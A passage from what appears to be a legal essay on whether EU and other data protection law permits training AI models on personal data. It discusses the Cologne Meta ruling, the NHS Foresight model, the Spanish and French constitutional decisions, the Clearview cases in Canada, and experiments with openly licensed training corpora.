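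For older posts, the judges therefore needed something else to outweigh the lack of expectation, and they relied on the opt-out and the importance of Meta's interest. To show that importance, they cited the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which states the goal of making Europe a leader in safe, trustworthy and ethical AI. They conceded that Meta's interest was mainly commercial but gave it extra weight because of this public goal, although the AI Act does not say that this particular training would serve it. In a constitutional case, the state would have had to show that its measure helps to achieve the public aim it invokes, but Meta did not have to show anything similar.

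The judges also limited their review to the training and the risk that the model reproduces personal data. They left out harms from later use, such as disinformation and manipulation, as not yet foreseeable. People could take separate action against those. The EDPB, by contrast, wants regulators to consider the possible consequences of a model's intended uses and whether the developer has taken steps to prevent misuse. When the German constitutional court reviewed laws on police software, it judged them by the widest use they allowed.

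Pesch goes further and argues that the judges did not seem to realise that Meta was training a general model. This is a little unfair, because the judges repeated the Hamburg regulator's point that Meta was developing stand-alone models open to everybody. But they used the point only to reject the idea that people expected the training. It was just as relevant to the risk, since strangers can prompt an open model in ways that Meta doesn't control.

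The weakest part of the balance concerns people who appear in other people's posts. The judges acknowledged that an objection protects such a person only if the account holder makes it, and that nobody can object to the use of posts from the accounts of schools, kindergartens or companies. Children's photos could also reach the training data through adults' accounts. Pesch adds that Meta's information page on objections tells users that it may still train on data about them that others share, even after they have objected. The argument for older posts depended on the opt-out, but the people in the third row of the table could not use it, so for them the judges relied on de-identification and the low probability of harm. Meta also promised at the hearing to leave out of future training any data that people asked it to delete, so the information would gradually disappear from later models.

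### Sensitive data and "activation"

Article 9 was the hardest part of the case for Meta. The judges had no doubt that the training data would contain special-category data. They also accepted that the CJEU's rule on mixed data applied, whether or not Meta was looking for such data.

The judges held that the exception for data that people have manifestly made public covers what users reveal about themselves, because an average user who posts publicly must know that anyone can read the post and find it through a search engine. The exception did not cover what users write about friends and relatives, because nobody can waive this protection for another person. Read literally, the rule should therefore have decided the case in the association's favour.

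The judges avoided this by introducing a requirement of "activation" (*Aktivierung*). In their view, the ban would apply to an untargeted use of someone's data in training only once that person had asked for the data to be removed from the post or the training set. They based this on the CJEU's 2019 ruling on requests to remove links from search engines. The law firm analysis *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (Freshfields, 2025) traces the idea to the *Google Spain* ruling of 2014, but the judgment cites the later case. The judges added that the CJEU's strict rulings concerned personalised advertising and online orders for medicines, which differ from training a model.

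The judges also reasoned that large datasets always contain some sensitive data, that anonymising them is impracticable, and that asking everyone for consent is often unreasonable, so a literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI in Europe. The EU legislature recognised in the AI Act that such models need vast amounts of text and images but wrote no special permission for training them, so the judges inferred that it did not consider such training unlawful. Freshfields finds this reasoning compelling and argues that a ban based on an overly broad reading of Article 9 would itself be disproportionate.

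The inference from the legislature's silence is open to doubt. Earlier in the judgment, the judges had pointed out that the AI Act leaves the GDPR untouched in principle. The AI Act also expressly lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data under certain conditions, and the judges took this exception as a sign that the legislature had the GDPR in mind and saw no need to regulate untargeted use. One could equally conclude that the legislature would have written an exception for untargeted use if it had wanted one.

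The comparison with search engines has a more practical flaw. Someone worried about a search engine can search for their own name, find the link and have it removed. A person whose illness is mentioned in a friend's post cannot check a training set this way. If they find out after training, their request comes too late for the existing model, as the judges admitted in noting that deletion is possible only to a limited extent. Pesch objects that the judges in effect allowed sensitive data to be processed on the basis of a legitimate interest, which the GDPR does not permit. Strictly, the judges held that the ban on processing such data did not yet apply, but this makes little difference to the person concerned.

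Valentino Halim, a business lawyer, welcomed the outcome but told heise online that parts of the reasoning were quite surprising and that it remained to be seen whether the CJEU would agree. The federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

### How far the judgment reaches

The Cologne judges decided an urgent application after a brief review of the facts. They could not refer questions to the CJEU in such proceedings, but said that a court in full proceedings would have to consider referring the activation question. The association had limited its application to public posts, so the judges did not decide whether Meta may train on conversations with its AI. Meta started training on the day the court published its written reasons. The Hamburg regulator dropped a plan to take urgent measures of its own the same day, for the sake of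 a consistent European position.

The judgment also fits platforms better than companies that crawl the web. The judges relied on notices to account holders, an objection form and settings that make posts non-public, and a crawler cannot offer most of these to the people whose pages it copies. They also said that scraping would be considerably more intrusive. Freshfields nevertheless presents the decision as a road map for companies in general. Tsakiliotis takes almost the opposite position to the judges and is stricter on platforms that train on their members' data than on companies that scrape the web.

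The judges also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from different services without consent. In their view, "combining" means linking the data of the same person, and Meta was only putting posts from both platforms into one unsorted dataset. Pesch's sources recalled that the judges had leaned towards the opposite view at the hearing. The idea that training is not aimed at anyone in particular recurs throughout the judgment and explains much of what the judges decided about Article 9 and the risk of harm.

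A second German court soon disagreed on Article 9, but in a case it dismissed for another reason. SOMI, a Dutch consumer foundation, applied for an injunction on 27 June 2025, a month after Meta had begun training. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August for lack of urgency, because SOMI had known of the plan since April and could have applied before the training started.

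The judges in Schleswig also commented on the substance. Meta had conceded that its model might reveal personal data about private individuals, though it considered the probability extremely low, and the judges concluded that such data must be in the training set and in the model. They thought Meta was very likely breaching Article 9 with regard to people without an account whose sensitive data appear in other people's posts. In their view, the ban applies to such data from the outset, so a court may not weigh them under Article 6(1)(f). They added that, unlike with a search engine, people cannot find out whether a model was trained on their data. These remarks are not binding because they did not decide the case, but they directly contradict the activation idea.

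Supporters of the Cologne result can answer that a literal reading of Article 9 would forbid nearly all large-scale training in Europe. BDK Advokati, which likes the result, acknowledges that the GDPR leaves room for both strict and permissive readings, and that the choice depends largely on the interpreter's policy preferences.

### Published posts and unpublished files

The reasoning in the Cologne case offers little help to the insurer in example (a). As a public authority it cannot rely on Article 6(1)(f), and its patients never published their diagnoses. The developer that receives the files might claim an interest of its own, but almost nothing that helped Meta applies to it, because the files were not public, the patients had no reason to expect the training, and nobody has given them a way to object. Activation would not help either, because the Cologne judges reserved it for training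 that does not target sensitive data, and a developer that acquires insurance records wants the health data. If the developer trained the model anyway, a regulator could order it to erase the files and perhaps the model. An anonymous model would fall outside the GDPR, but the developer would first have to show that the chance of extracting any patient's data from it was insignificant.

In example (b), the company would probably win before the Cologne court if it copied Meta's safeguards. A clear announcement of its plans would cover the woman's recent posts, and she could use the objection form for the older ones, which make up most of her fifteen years of posts. She published her political opinions herself. If she ignored the notice, the judges would hold that she had a fair chance to keep her posts out.

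Her brother has no form to fill in. Under the Cologne court's approach, the ban on using the post about his illness would take effect only after he asked for its removal, so he would first have to learn that the post exists and that the company trains on such posts. If he asked after training had finished, the company would leave the post out of its next model, but the current model would keep whatever it had retained. On the view expressed by the Schleswig court, the company broke the law when it added the post to the training data, however small the risk to him. Only the CJEU can settle which court is right.

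## Whether training a general model can be a specified purpose

The Cologne judges accepted that Meta had described its interest precisely enough, but they did not ask whether training fits the reasons people had for sharing their posts. A company that scrapes the web to train a model has to specify its purpose, and a platform or an insurer that already holds the data also has to show that training is compatible with the purpose it collected the data for.

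*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, describes the purpose as the reference point for judging whether processing is necessary and how long it may last. "Training a general model" is a poor reference point because it makes no item of data clearly unnecessary and sets no end point, since there is always another model to train. The EU's data protection advisers warned in their 2013 opinion that a phrase such as "future research" is usually too vague without more detail.

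A developer can specify its purpose more precisely by stating which languages and sources it will train on, what it will leave out, which product it is building and when it will delete the corpus. A regulator could check each of these. But the developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with the finished model, and there is disagreement over whether it has to. Those who want a statute first say it does, because permission to train is in effect permission for every later use. The Cologne judges treated training separately from later use and left harms from later use to later lawsuits.

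### The five compatibility factors

The table applies the factors in Article 6(4) to the insurer's files in example (a) and the social network posts in example (b).

| Factor | Insurer's files | Public posts |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Almost none between paying for treatment and building a general model | Weak, though the company may say that both services help people find information |
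| Context of collection | Compulsory membership and medical confidentiality | A voluntary account and posts open to anyone, most of them older than any announcement about AI |
| Nature of the data | Diagnoses throughout | Mostly ordinary, with some politics, some illness and some children |
| Consequences for people | Serious if the model reveals a patient's diagnosis | Slight, unless the model reproduces or connects what someone wrote |
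| Safeguards | Removal of names and other direct identifiers | Removal of identifiers, advance notice and an objection form |

The insurer fails nearly all of the factors in Article 6(4). The social network company has a real argument, but only because its safeguards may make up for the weak link between the original purpose and training. Article 6(4) gives the factors no weights or order, and it leaves the first assessment to the company that wants the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary" for this reason. They add that the test becomes even looser when data pass through several holders, since each can find its own use compatible with the previous one.

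I would put more weight on the link than companies do.

Under the 2013 opinion, a reuse is more problematic the further it is from the original purpose, and building a stand-alone model that anyone can use is very different from showing holiday photos to friends. Safeguards reduce the harm, but they don't make the purposes any closer.

The consequences factor also has a gap, because it covers only consequences for the people whose data the controller reuses. If a model trained on the insurer's files helps an employer guess which applicants are likely to fall ill, the applicants suffer the harm, though most of them may never have been in the files.

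### Research and statistics

A controller does not have to compare the new purpose with the original one if the new use counts as scientific research or statistics, which the GDPR presumes to be compatible. Article 89(1) still requires safeguards, including that the controller use as little data as it can. If the work is possible with data that no longer identify anyone, the controller must use those.

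Developers who describe pretraining as research can rely on the preamble's broad definition of research. Training a large model involves experiments whose results nobody can predict, and some developers publish what they learn. But under so broad a definition, any company with an engineering department could reuse its customers' data, and the presumption would leave the rule with little effect. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier read the research privilege as a preference for purposes that benefit the public, and think the case for medical research does not extend to reuse for private gain. The wording gives their reading limited support, because "in the public interest" in Article 5(1)(b) qualifies only archiving.

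A better dividing line is between the experiment and the product. A laboratory that trains a model to study how training works can plausibly rely on the presumption. Selling access to the model is a different purpose, and the presumption doesn't cover it merely because the research came first.

Pretraining is statistical in the ordinary sense, because it estimates how likely each token is to follow others, but it has trouble meeting the preamble's two conditions for a statistical purpose, that the result be aggregate data and that it not support decisions about a particular person. A model that has memorised someone's address fails the first condition. A general model without limits on its use fails the second, because a customer can ask it to assess a job applicant. A developer could try to meet both conditions by testing for memorisation and banning such uses, but few general models come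 with a ban that the developer can enforce against everyone.

### Foresight

England's health service has already tested how far a specified purpose can extend. In 2020 it began to collect coded records from GP practices for COVID-19 purposes only. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a medical privacy campaign group, describes the collection as the entire coded GP history of every patient who had not opted out. Researchers could use these records, linked to hospital and other data, inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed computing system. Many got access through a consortium run by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) to study COVID-19 and heart disease.

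Researchers at University College London and King's College London used this route to build Foresight. They turned each patient's coded history into a sequence of tokens and trained a model to predict the next medical event, much as a language model predicts the next word. An earlier version was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital. The national version used records of about 57 million people, though published counts go as low as 51 million, covering events from November 2018 to the end of 2023. According to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of the developers' slides, the model could estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary at any future time.

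Foresight is therefore general within medicine. The slides list preventive care, forecasting of hospital workloads and simulated clinical trials as possible uses, and mention the restriction to COVID-19 research in a footnote. The project's HDR UK register entry also includes the aim of exemplifying "UK Sovereign foundation models".

HDR UK and the universities announced the model in May 2025, and GPs objected within weeks. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, through their joint IT committee, told NHS England they had not known about the training. They asked it to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The college's chair wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection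 officer reviewed it (Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that NHS England defended itself by citing the closed environment and a data-sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed. The complaint by medConfidential suggests that the group could have reviewed the agreement without considering the model. The group discussed the consortium's application in June 2020 and July 2021, but work on the model began only in 2023, and medConfidential found no minutes that mention it. A board at HDR UK's own data science centre approved individual projects under the consortium's general permission. In June 2025 NHS England ended that arrangement and sent pending projects to its independent advisory group, which did not support most of them at first.

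The regulator's view is harder to establish. In *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), the ICO answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld parts of it. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* gives the fullest account of the outcome, though its tone is very hostile. It reports that the ICO held NHS England responsible as controller and accepted its word that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, but found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules.

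NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* lists Foresight as "currently paused", and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted the project for approval since the pause. medConfidential also quotes a preprint that Foresight's developers published in August 2026. Before the pause, they had trained several versions, one on the full dataset, and tested predictions of "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes", but had not yet asked to export any results.

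In February 2026, the government widened the permitted use of the GP data by directing NHS England to share them for health research unrelated to COVID-19, subject to conditions (NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026)). Pulse reported that participants must explicitly consent to sharing with each study, or someone must consent on their behalf. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* describes this as "a new purpose" for data it already collects. The change does not cover Foresight, because the 57 million people whose data it used were not asked for consent.

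Foresight does fairly well on the Article 6(4) factors alone. University researchers built it for medicine, the records had no names, the model stayed in a closed system, and the companies that supplied computing power could not see the data. The research presumption should cover Foresight if it covers any model. But the health service had collected the GP records under a legal direction for COVID-19 purposes, and a favourable compatibility assessment cannot widen a limit set by law.

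The dispute was over whether building a general medical predictor is COVID-19 research. The developers can argue that the pandemic affected almost every part of medicine, including through delayed diagnoses, so a model of its effects must cover almost everything. But the same reasoning would make nearly all health research count as COVID-19 research. The researchers tested the model only on COVID-19 outcomes, but it learned to predict other health outcomes too. Even medConfidential accepts that the researchers could have done the project safely through the agreed process. Its main complaint is that the people who wanted the data decided what the purpose included.

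### Purpose limitation for models

Foresight's records remained personal data, so data protection law still applied to them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are more worried about what happens when the law stops applying. They imagine psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteering voice recordings, which researchers use to train a model to detect depression and anxiety. The researchers properly anonymise the data and the model. They may then sell the model to an insurer, which can run it on recordings of people who call its hotline, or they may give the insurer the patients' recordings to train its own model. The GDPR's purpose limitation prevents neither, because it no longer applies once the data are anonymous.

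Their remedy is to let developers train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trained on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. The hospital's model could help diagnose patients anywhere, but insurers could not use it to set premiums.

The argument for this rule is that a model can harm people whose data was never used to train it. A caller to the hotline has no right to object to the training, and neither an opt-out nor consent from the patients protects the caller. The GDPR does apply when the insurer assesses a particular caller, but people who need insurance can hardly refuse consent, and a single misuse is hard to prove. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that the law must control who may hold such a model and for what purpose, before anyone applies it. They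 also expect the rule to help research, since patients will share data more readily if they know that the results will stay in medicine.

An opponent would answer, under the necessity step, that banning insurers from using such predictions would protect callers equally well and leave the model available for other good uses. That reply is fair where the harmful uses are few and easy to name, but weaker where the model can move between companies for years and a regulator learns of each new use only after it has caused harm.

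### General models and downloadable weights

The hospital's model has a purpose that the law can hold people to. A general model trained on a web crawl uses text that people wrote for millions of different purposes, such as posting on a gardening forum or announcing a funeral. Read strictly, the proposal would forbid such models, because no use matches all of those purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes ask only for "compatible" purposes, but that brings back the compatibility test, whose criteria they call arbitrary.

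Their enforcement scheme works better. Before training, a developer would have to assess the risks of possible uses, including ones it does not intend. If any were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model in a public database, and they expect this to happen regularly with very large models. But a truthful entry for a general model would still list almost any purpose, and India's judges refused to accept that breadth in the Aadhaar case. A list of forbidden uses, such as scoring insurance applicants or compiling profiles of private individuals, would be easier to write and to check. It would no longer tie the use of data to the purpose it was collected for, but it would keep most of the protection for people like the caller.

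Downloadable weights, the published parameters of a model, are harder to control. Under the proposal, a developer could still publish them, but the model's stated purpose would bind everyone who uses or modifies it. This may restrain an insurer that a regulator already inspects, but it will have little effect on an anonymous user with a copy on a private computer, and nobody can recall the copies.

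Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would therefore let an authority refuse publication of a risky model and require "hosted access", in which people send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer could then cut off a user who breaks the limits. NHS England already does something similar by keeping Foresight inside its closed environment. The drawback is that the developer decides who may use the model, so it keeps much of the power that the proposal was meant to limit. But independent researchers could at least examine the model, and an outside authority would have to check the developer's decisions. HDR UK's board had no such check when it approved Foresight.

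## Whether publishing something online lowers its protection

Unlike the medical records used to train Foresight, most pretraining text was already on open web pages when a crawler copied it. Developers argue that people who publish something give up much of their control over it. EU courts accept this only in part. The Cologne court counted the public status of posts in Meta's favour, but the CJEU held that Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation did not permit Meta to process other data about it.

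In constitutional rulings, Spanish and French courts asked whether the state had justified the harvesting of people's data, while a judge in the Canadian province of Alberta asked whether the state had justified restricting it.

### Political opinions in Spain

In 2018 Spain's parliament added an article on personal data to its election law. The first paragraph treated political parties' collection of people's political opinions as being in the "public interest" if the parties offered "adequate safeguards". The socialist group, which proposed the change, wanted to prevent a repeat of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which data on 50 million Facebook users was used for election marketing. The national ombudsman challenged the paragraph because it did not define the safeguards, name anyone to set them or limit the sources of the data.

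The government's lawyer replied that parties need to know voters' opinions to plan their campaigns, which helps democracy work. The lawyer also argued that the GDPR, the Spanish data protection act and a circular from the data protection agency already contained the safeguards.

In *STC 76/2019, de 22 de mayo de 2019* (2019), Spain's Constitutional Court declared the paragraph void. The court held that the law itself must name the interest that justifies the restriction. In 2000 it had rejected "public interest" as too vague, since everything the administration does is supposed to serve it. The legislature must also provide the safeguards, and the court regarded a lack of them as about as serious an interference as a direct intrusion. The paragraph failed on these points before the court considered necessity or balance.

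The void paragraph did not mention websites, so the ruling does not ban scraping political opinions from the web. The second paragraph, which the ombudsman did not challenge, lets parties use personal data from websites and other public sources during election periods. The reasoning still matters for public data. The judges said the safeguards a law needs depend on the kind of processing, the nature of the data and the risk of abuse. They did not list whether the data are public, so publication would count only if it made abuse less likely or less serious.

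A web corpus contains many people's political opinions. On the Spanish reasoning, a law permitting training on them would have to name the public interest and contain the safeguards itself, rather than leave them to a regulator's later guidance. The safeguards that helped Meta in Cologne came largely from such guidance and from Meta's own promises. But the Spanish judges also remarked that collecting data for statistics does not raise the same problems as collecting them for a specific purpose. A developer could use that remark, like the German exception for statistics, to argue for weaker safeguards.

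### Public posts and the French tax authorities

The French Constitutional Council considered the use of public posts in its decision 2019-796 DC of 27 December 2019. The budget law for 2020 let the tax and customs authorities run a three-year trial, using software to collect and analyse what people had published on online platforms for signs of undeclared businesses, false claims to live abroad and smuggling.

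The Council held that the trial interfered with privacy even though anyone could read the posts. The software would indiscriminately gather large amounts of data about many people, then combine the data and look for correlations. The Council added that people might use the platforms less or say less on them, so the trial also interfered with freedom of expression.

It nevertheless upheld most of the scheme. Fighting tax fraud is an aim of constitutional rank in France, and the law set detailed limits. The authorities could collect only what people had deliberately disclosed about themselves on pages that anyone could read without a password or registration. They could not use facial recognition. They had to destroy sensitive data and plainly irrelevant data within five days and most other data within thirty, unless the data pointed to an offence. An official had to assess each case before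 the authorities took action against anyone.

The law would also have let the authorities search for people who had ignored a formal demand to file a tax return. This part failed the necessity step because the authorities already knew about these offences and did not need the software to discover them.

On this reasoning, publication makes harvesting easier to justify but does not remove the need to justify it. A developer could adopt some of the French limits by skipping pages behind a login and deleting the corpus on a fixed date. It could not easily destroy all sensitive data within five days, because it would first have to find that data in billions of pages. It counts in developers' favour that, unlike the French authorities, they are not looking for people to penalise.

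### Clearview and the search engines

The Canadian cases concern Clearview AI, a US company that sells facial recognition software, mainly to police forces. The software copies photographs of faces from public websites and converts each face into a numerical code. A customer uploads a photograph and receives matching images, with links to the pages they came from. In 2021 Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview had broken the law, and Alberta's commissioner ordered it to stop collecting Albertans' images and delete those it had.

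Alberta's privacy act requires consent for collecting personal information, with an exception for information that is "publicly available". A regulation limited this exception to publications "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper". Clearview challenged the privacy commissioner's order against it in court. In May 2025 Justice Feasby accepted the commissioner's view that social media posts did not count as publications, but held that the regulation violated the freedom of expression guaranteed by Canada's Charter.

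*Privacy, internet scraping and Canadian privacy law* (Sookman, 2025) reprints the central passages of the Clearview judgment. Canadian law already protected the possession of expressive material, because people need it to form and express their thoughts. The judge extended this protection to gathering information, including by a bot, when the gathering is part of a process that conveys meaning to someone. The protection applied even though Clearview did this for money. The consent rule therefore limited Clearview's expression, and the province had to justify that limit under the Canadian version of the proportionality test.

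Clearview conceded that the rule had an important aim and helped to achieve it. The rule failed the necessity test because it also covered ordinary search engines, so Google would have needed consent from everyone whose image it indexed. The commissioner pointed out that website operators can opt out of Google's index, but the judge replied that Google would still need consent. The judge thought that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find their posts, and sometimes post for that reason. The rule also failed the final balancing step because search engines are so important to how people find information.

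The judge struck out the reference to magazines, books and newspapers, so "publication" now means something that a person has intentionally made public. Clearview still lost because, as Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* explains, the act separately requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and mass surveillance for profit did not qualify.

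### Why the restriction may need justifying

Neither Clearview nor Google was training a general model, but Sookman thinks the ruling strongly suggests that companies may collect people's published information for AI training if the purpose is reasonable. The law firm Dentons is more cautious and notes that copyright and websites' terms of use still apply.

There is a serious argument for training. People have always read what others published and used it to say something new. Developers do this with software, and the resulting models let millions of people ask questions and write texts. As even Tsakiliotis concedes, nobody can ask everyone on the web for consent, so a consent rule is in practice a ban. A state that wants to ban an expressive activity should have to show that no milder rule would protect people equally well. A milder rule could, for instance, forbid companies to publish private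 details that a model has retained. The fact that people wrote their posts for another purpose does not show that training harms them.

The interests of the people who use the model are easy to overlook because the GDPR first requires the developer to justify its use of personal data. But the EU Charter protects freedom of expression and information as well as personal data, and a court that weighed only privacy would leave those interests out.

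The Alberta ruling does not, however, show that a restriction on training would fail. The consent rule fell because it treated Google and Clearview alike, and the judge saw no good reason to restrict Google. A rule written just for training would not have that defect. The province would still have to defend the rule, but it could point out that the judge accepted its strong interest in posts on sites whose terms lead people to expect limited use. The judge's point about expectations also applies poorly to training. People who posted in 2015 knew that a search engine might list their page, but the Cologne judges found that Meta's users could not have expected AI training before the company announced it.

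The French decision exposes another weakness, because freedom of expression also counts against harvesting if harvesting makes people post less. A court would then have to compare what the model's users gain with what the people who wrote the text may stop saying. Neither the French nor the Albertan court had evidence that would settle the comparison for pretraining.

### The British Columbia appeal

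British Columbia's commissioner made a similar order, and the province's Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal in February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The province's exception is worded almost like Alberta's. The court found it reasonable to exclude social media from the exception, because users create most of the content there, while authors create the content of newspapers and books. It also rejected Clearview's argument that the privacy act balances two rights, holding that individuals have a right to control their information while organisations have only a need to use it.

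The appeal judges did not decide whether the act violates freedom of expression. They held that a court may use the Charter to interpret a provision only if its wording is ambiguous, and the commissioner had not considered the wording ambiguous. They cited the Alberta judgment on other points without criticising its constitutional part, so the two courts have not contradicted each other on the constitutional question. The law firm Torys (2025) noted that the lower court in British Columbia had not addressed that question either.

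The court approved the commissioners' list of factors for judging whether Clearview's purpose was reasonable: how sensitive the data is, whether the company's need is genuine, whether the collection meets that need, whether a less intrusive method would bring comparable benefits at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the gain. This is close to the four-step test, applied to a private company. Clearview failed it for four reasons. Its purpose was unrelated to why people had posted their pictures, and it took the pictures from websites that had not agreed. It could also harm the people pictured, for example by exposing them to investigation, and it put at risk the vast majority, who would never be linked to a crime.

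The first two reasons would apply to many web crawls. The last two are specific to a company whose product identifies people, so a developer of a general model might do better on them.

In April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). The court's docket showed no decision on that request in early June. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* lists no appeal ruling from Alberta and no ruling on the merits from Quebec, where Clearview brought a third challenge.

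For now, a crawler may collect Albertans' public posts without consent for a reasonable purpose, but it needs consent to collect British Columbians' public posts. Clearview said it could not tell where the people in its pictures lived. The appeal judges treated its dependence on data from everywhere as a reason to apply their province's law to it. A developer that crawls the whole web may also be unable to tell where people live, and in practice could end up following the stricter province's rule for both.

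### What separates the cases

| | Spain | France | Alberta | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | Political parties | Tax and customs authorities | A private company | A private company |
| Aimed at individuals? | Possibly, through their opinions | Yes, suspected offenders | Yes, anyone with a photograph online | Yes, as in Alberta |
| Limits in the law | "Adequate safeguards", undefined | Sources, uses and deletion dates | Consent and a reasonable purpose | Consent and a reasonable purpose |
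| What failed | The law allowing collection, for vagueness | One use, at necessity | The consent rule, at necessity and balance | Nothing in the law |
| Result | Provision void | Mostly upheld | Exception widened, order stands | Order stands |

Part of the difference comes from who collected the data. Spain's judges held political parties to a strict standard partly because parties perform a public function, while a company, unlike a tax office, can invoke its own freedom of expression. But Clearview lost in both provinces despite that freedom, and the better explanation is that it set out to identify people. Pretraining does not aim to identify anyone, so each of these courts would probably consider it a less serious interference, at least if the finished model reveals little about private individuals.

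Legal safeguards matter most where the state authorises the collection, as the contrast between Spain and France shows. Alberta's judge could widen the exception for public data with less risk because the reasonable-purpose rule still applied. Without such a rule, a wide exception would leave people with little protection once they had posted something.

In two of the rulings, it also matters who made the information public. The French authorities could use only what people had disclosed about themselves. Alberta's exception, even after the judge widened it, covers information only if it is reasonable to assume that the person concerned provided it. The information about the holidays and politics of the woman in example (b) meets both conditions. The information about her brother meets neither, nor does the information about most people who appear in obituaries and court reports. A developer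 that relied on these rulings would have to separate what people wrote about themselves from what others wrote about them, but a crawler does not record the difference.

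## Whether personal data are needed, and what stays in the model

Since a crawler does not record who wrote about whom, a developer could best protect the brother in example (b) by leaving such text out. Whether the necessity step can require this depends on how much worse the model would be without the text. If the text stays in, the severity of the harm depends largely on how much of the text someone can extract from the model. Researchers have run experiments on both points, though few had this legal test in mind.

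### Models trained on restricted data

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set out to train language models only on text in the public domain or under an open licence. They collected eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, US court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on this text and compared them with models of similar size on eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

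| Model | Training tokens | Average score, 11 tests | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, shorter run | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 |
| Comma, longer run | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 |

The Comma models roughly match models from 2023 and 2024 that used unlicensed text and had an equal amount of training. They fall far behind Qwen3, whose developer trained it on 18 to 36 times as many tokens. The two coding tests account for about half of the gap between Qwen3 and the first Comma model, and a shortage of text about people can hardly explain that half. The smaller amount of training text is a more likely cause. Kandpal and colleagues had so little additional text for the longer run that they repeated the first mixture, going through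 some sources up to sixteen times.

On HellaSwag, however, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Comma trails even models with the same training budget. In a smaller experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens each from different collections. The model trained on their own collection scored 39.9 on HellaSwag, against 48.2 for one trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, although their model did slightly better on academic knowledge. The amount of text cannot explain the HellaSwag gap because it was the same for both models. They point to research that links HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in their collection.

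This is the best evidence in the developers' favour, because it suggests that models learn something from ordinary people's writing that they don't learn from patents and court decisions. It does not show that the training data need to identify the bloggers or describe their relatives' illnesses.

Comma was also trained on personal data. Its sources include forum posts, chat logs, parliamentary debates and court decisions, which name many people, and the team removed only email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The experiment measures how respecting copyright licences affects performance, not how removing personal data does. The people described in a text have no say in whether its author licenses it openly.

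Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, went further with a pair of Swiss models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They checked which of about two million of the largest websites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted those sites' pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, except in mathematical texts and code, where the filter raised too many false alarms.

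The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 per cent on tests of general language understanding, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3. On factual knowledge it scored 58.9, against 66.7 for Llama and 72.5 for Qwen2.5 72B. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 51.4 on tests the team had not used during development, against 65.8 for Llama 3.3 70B.

A lack of personal data cannot explain these gaps, because most of the personal data stayed in the training data. Nor can the amount of text, since Apertus and Llama 3.1 were both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Other differences seem more important. The Swiss team devoted about 40 per cent of its text to languages other than English, covering 1,811 languages in all, and a tight schedule kept it from tuning the training properly.

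Respecting opt-outs probably does little harm to model performance. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without pages from sites that block AI crawlers. It found almost no difference in general knowledge, but found that models for specialised fields may benefit from high-quality copyrighted sources. If dropping the blocked pages makes no measurable difference, a developer will struggle to argue that those pages were necessary, at least for a small general model.

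Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) kept the same data rules for the next version, released in October 2026. Their smaller model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including those whose developers do not disclose their data. But they concede that fully open models are less capable than others.

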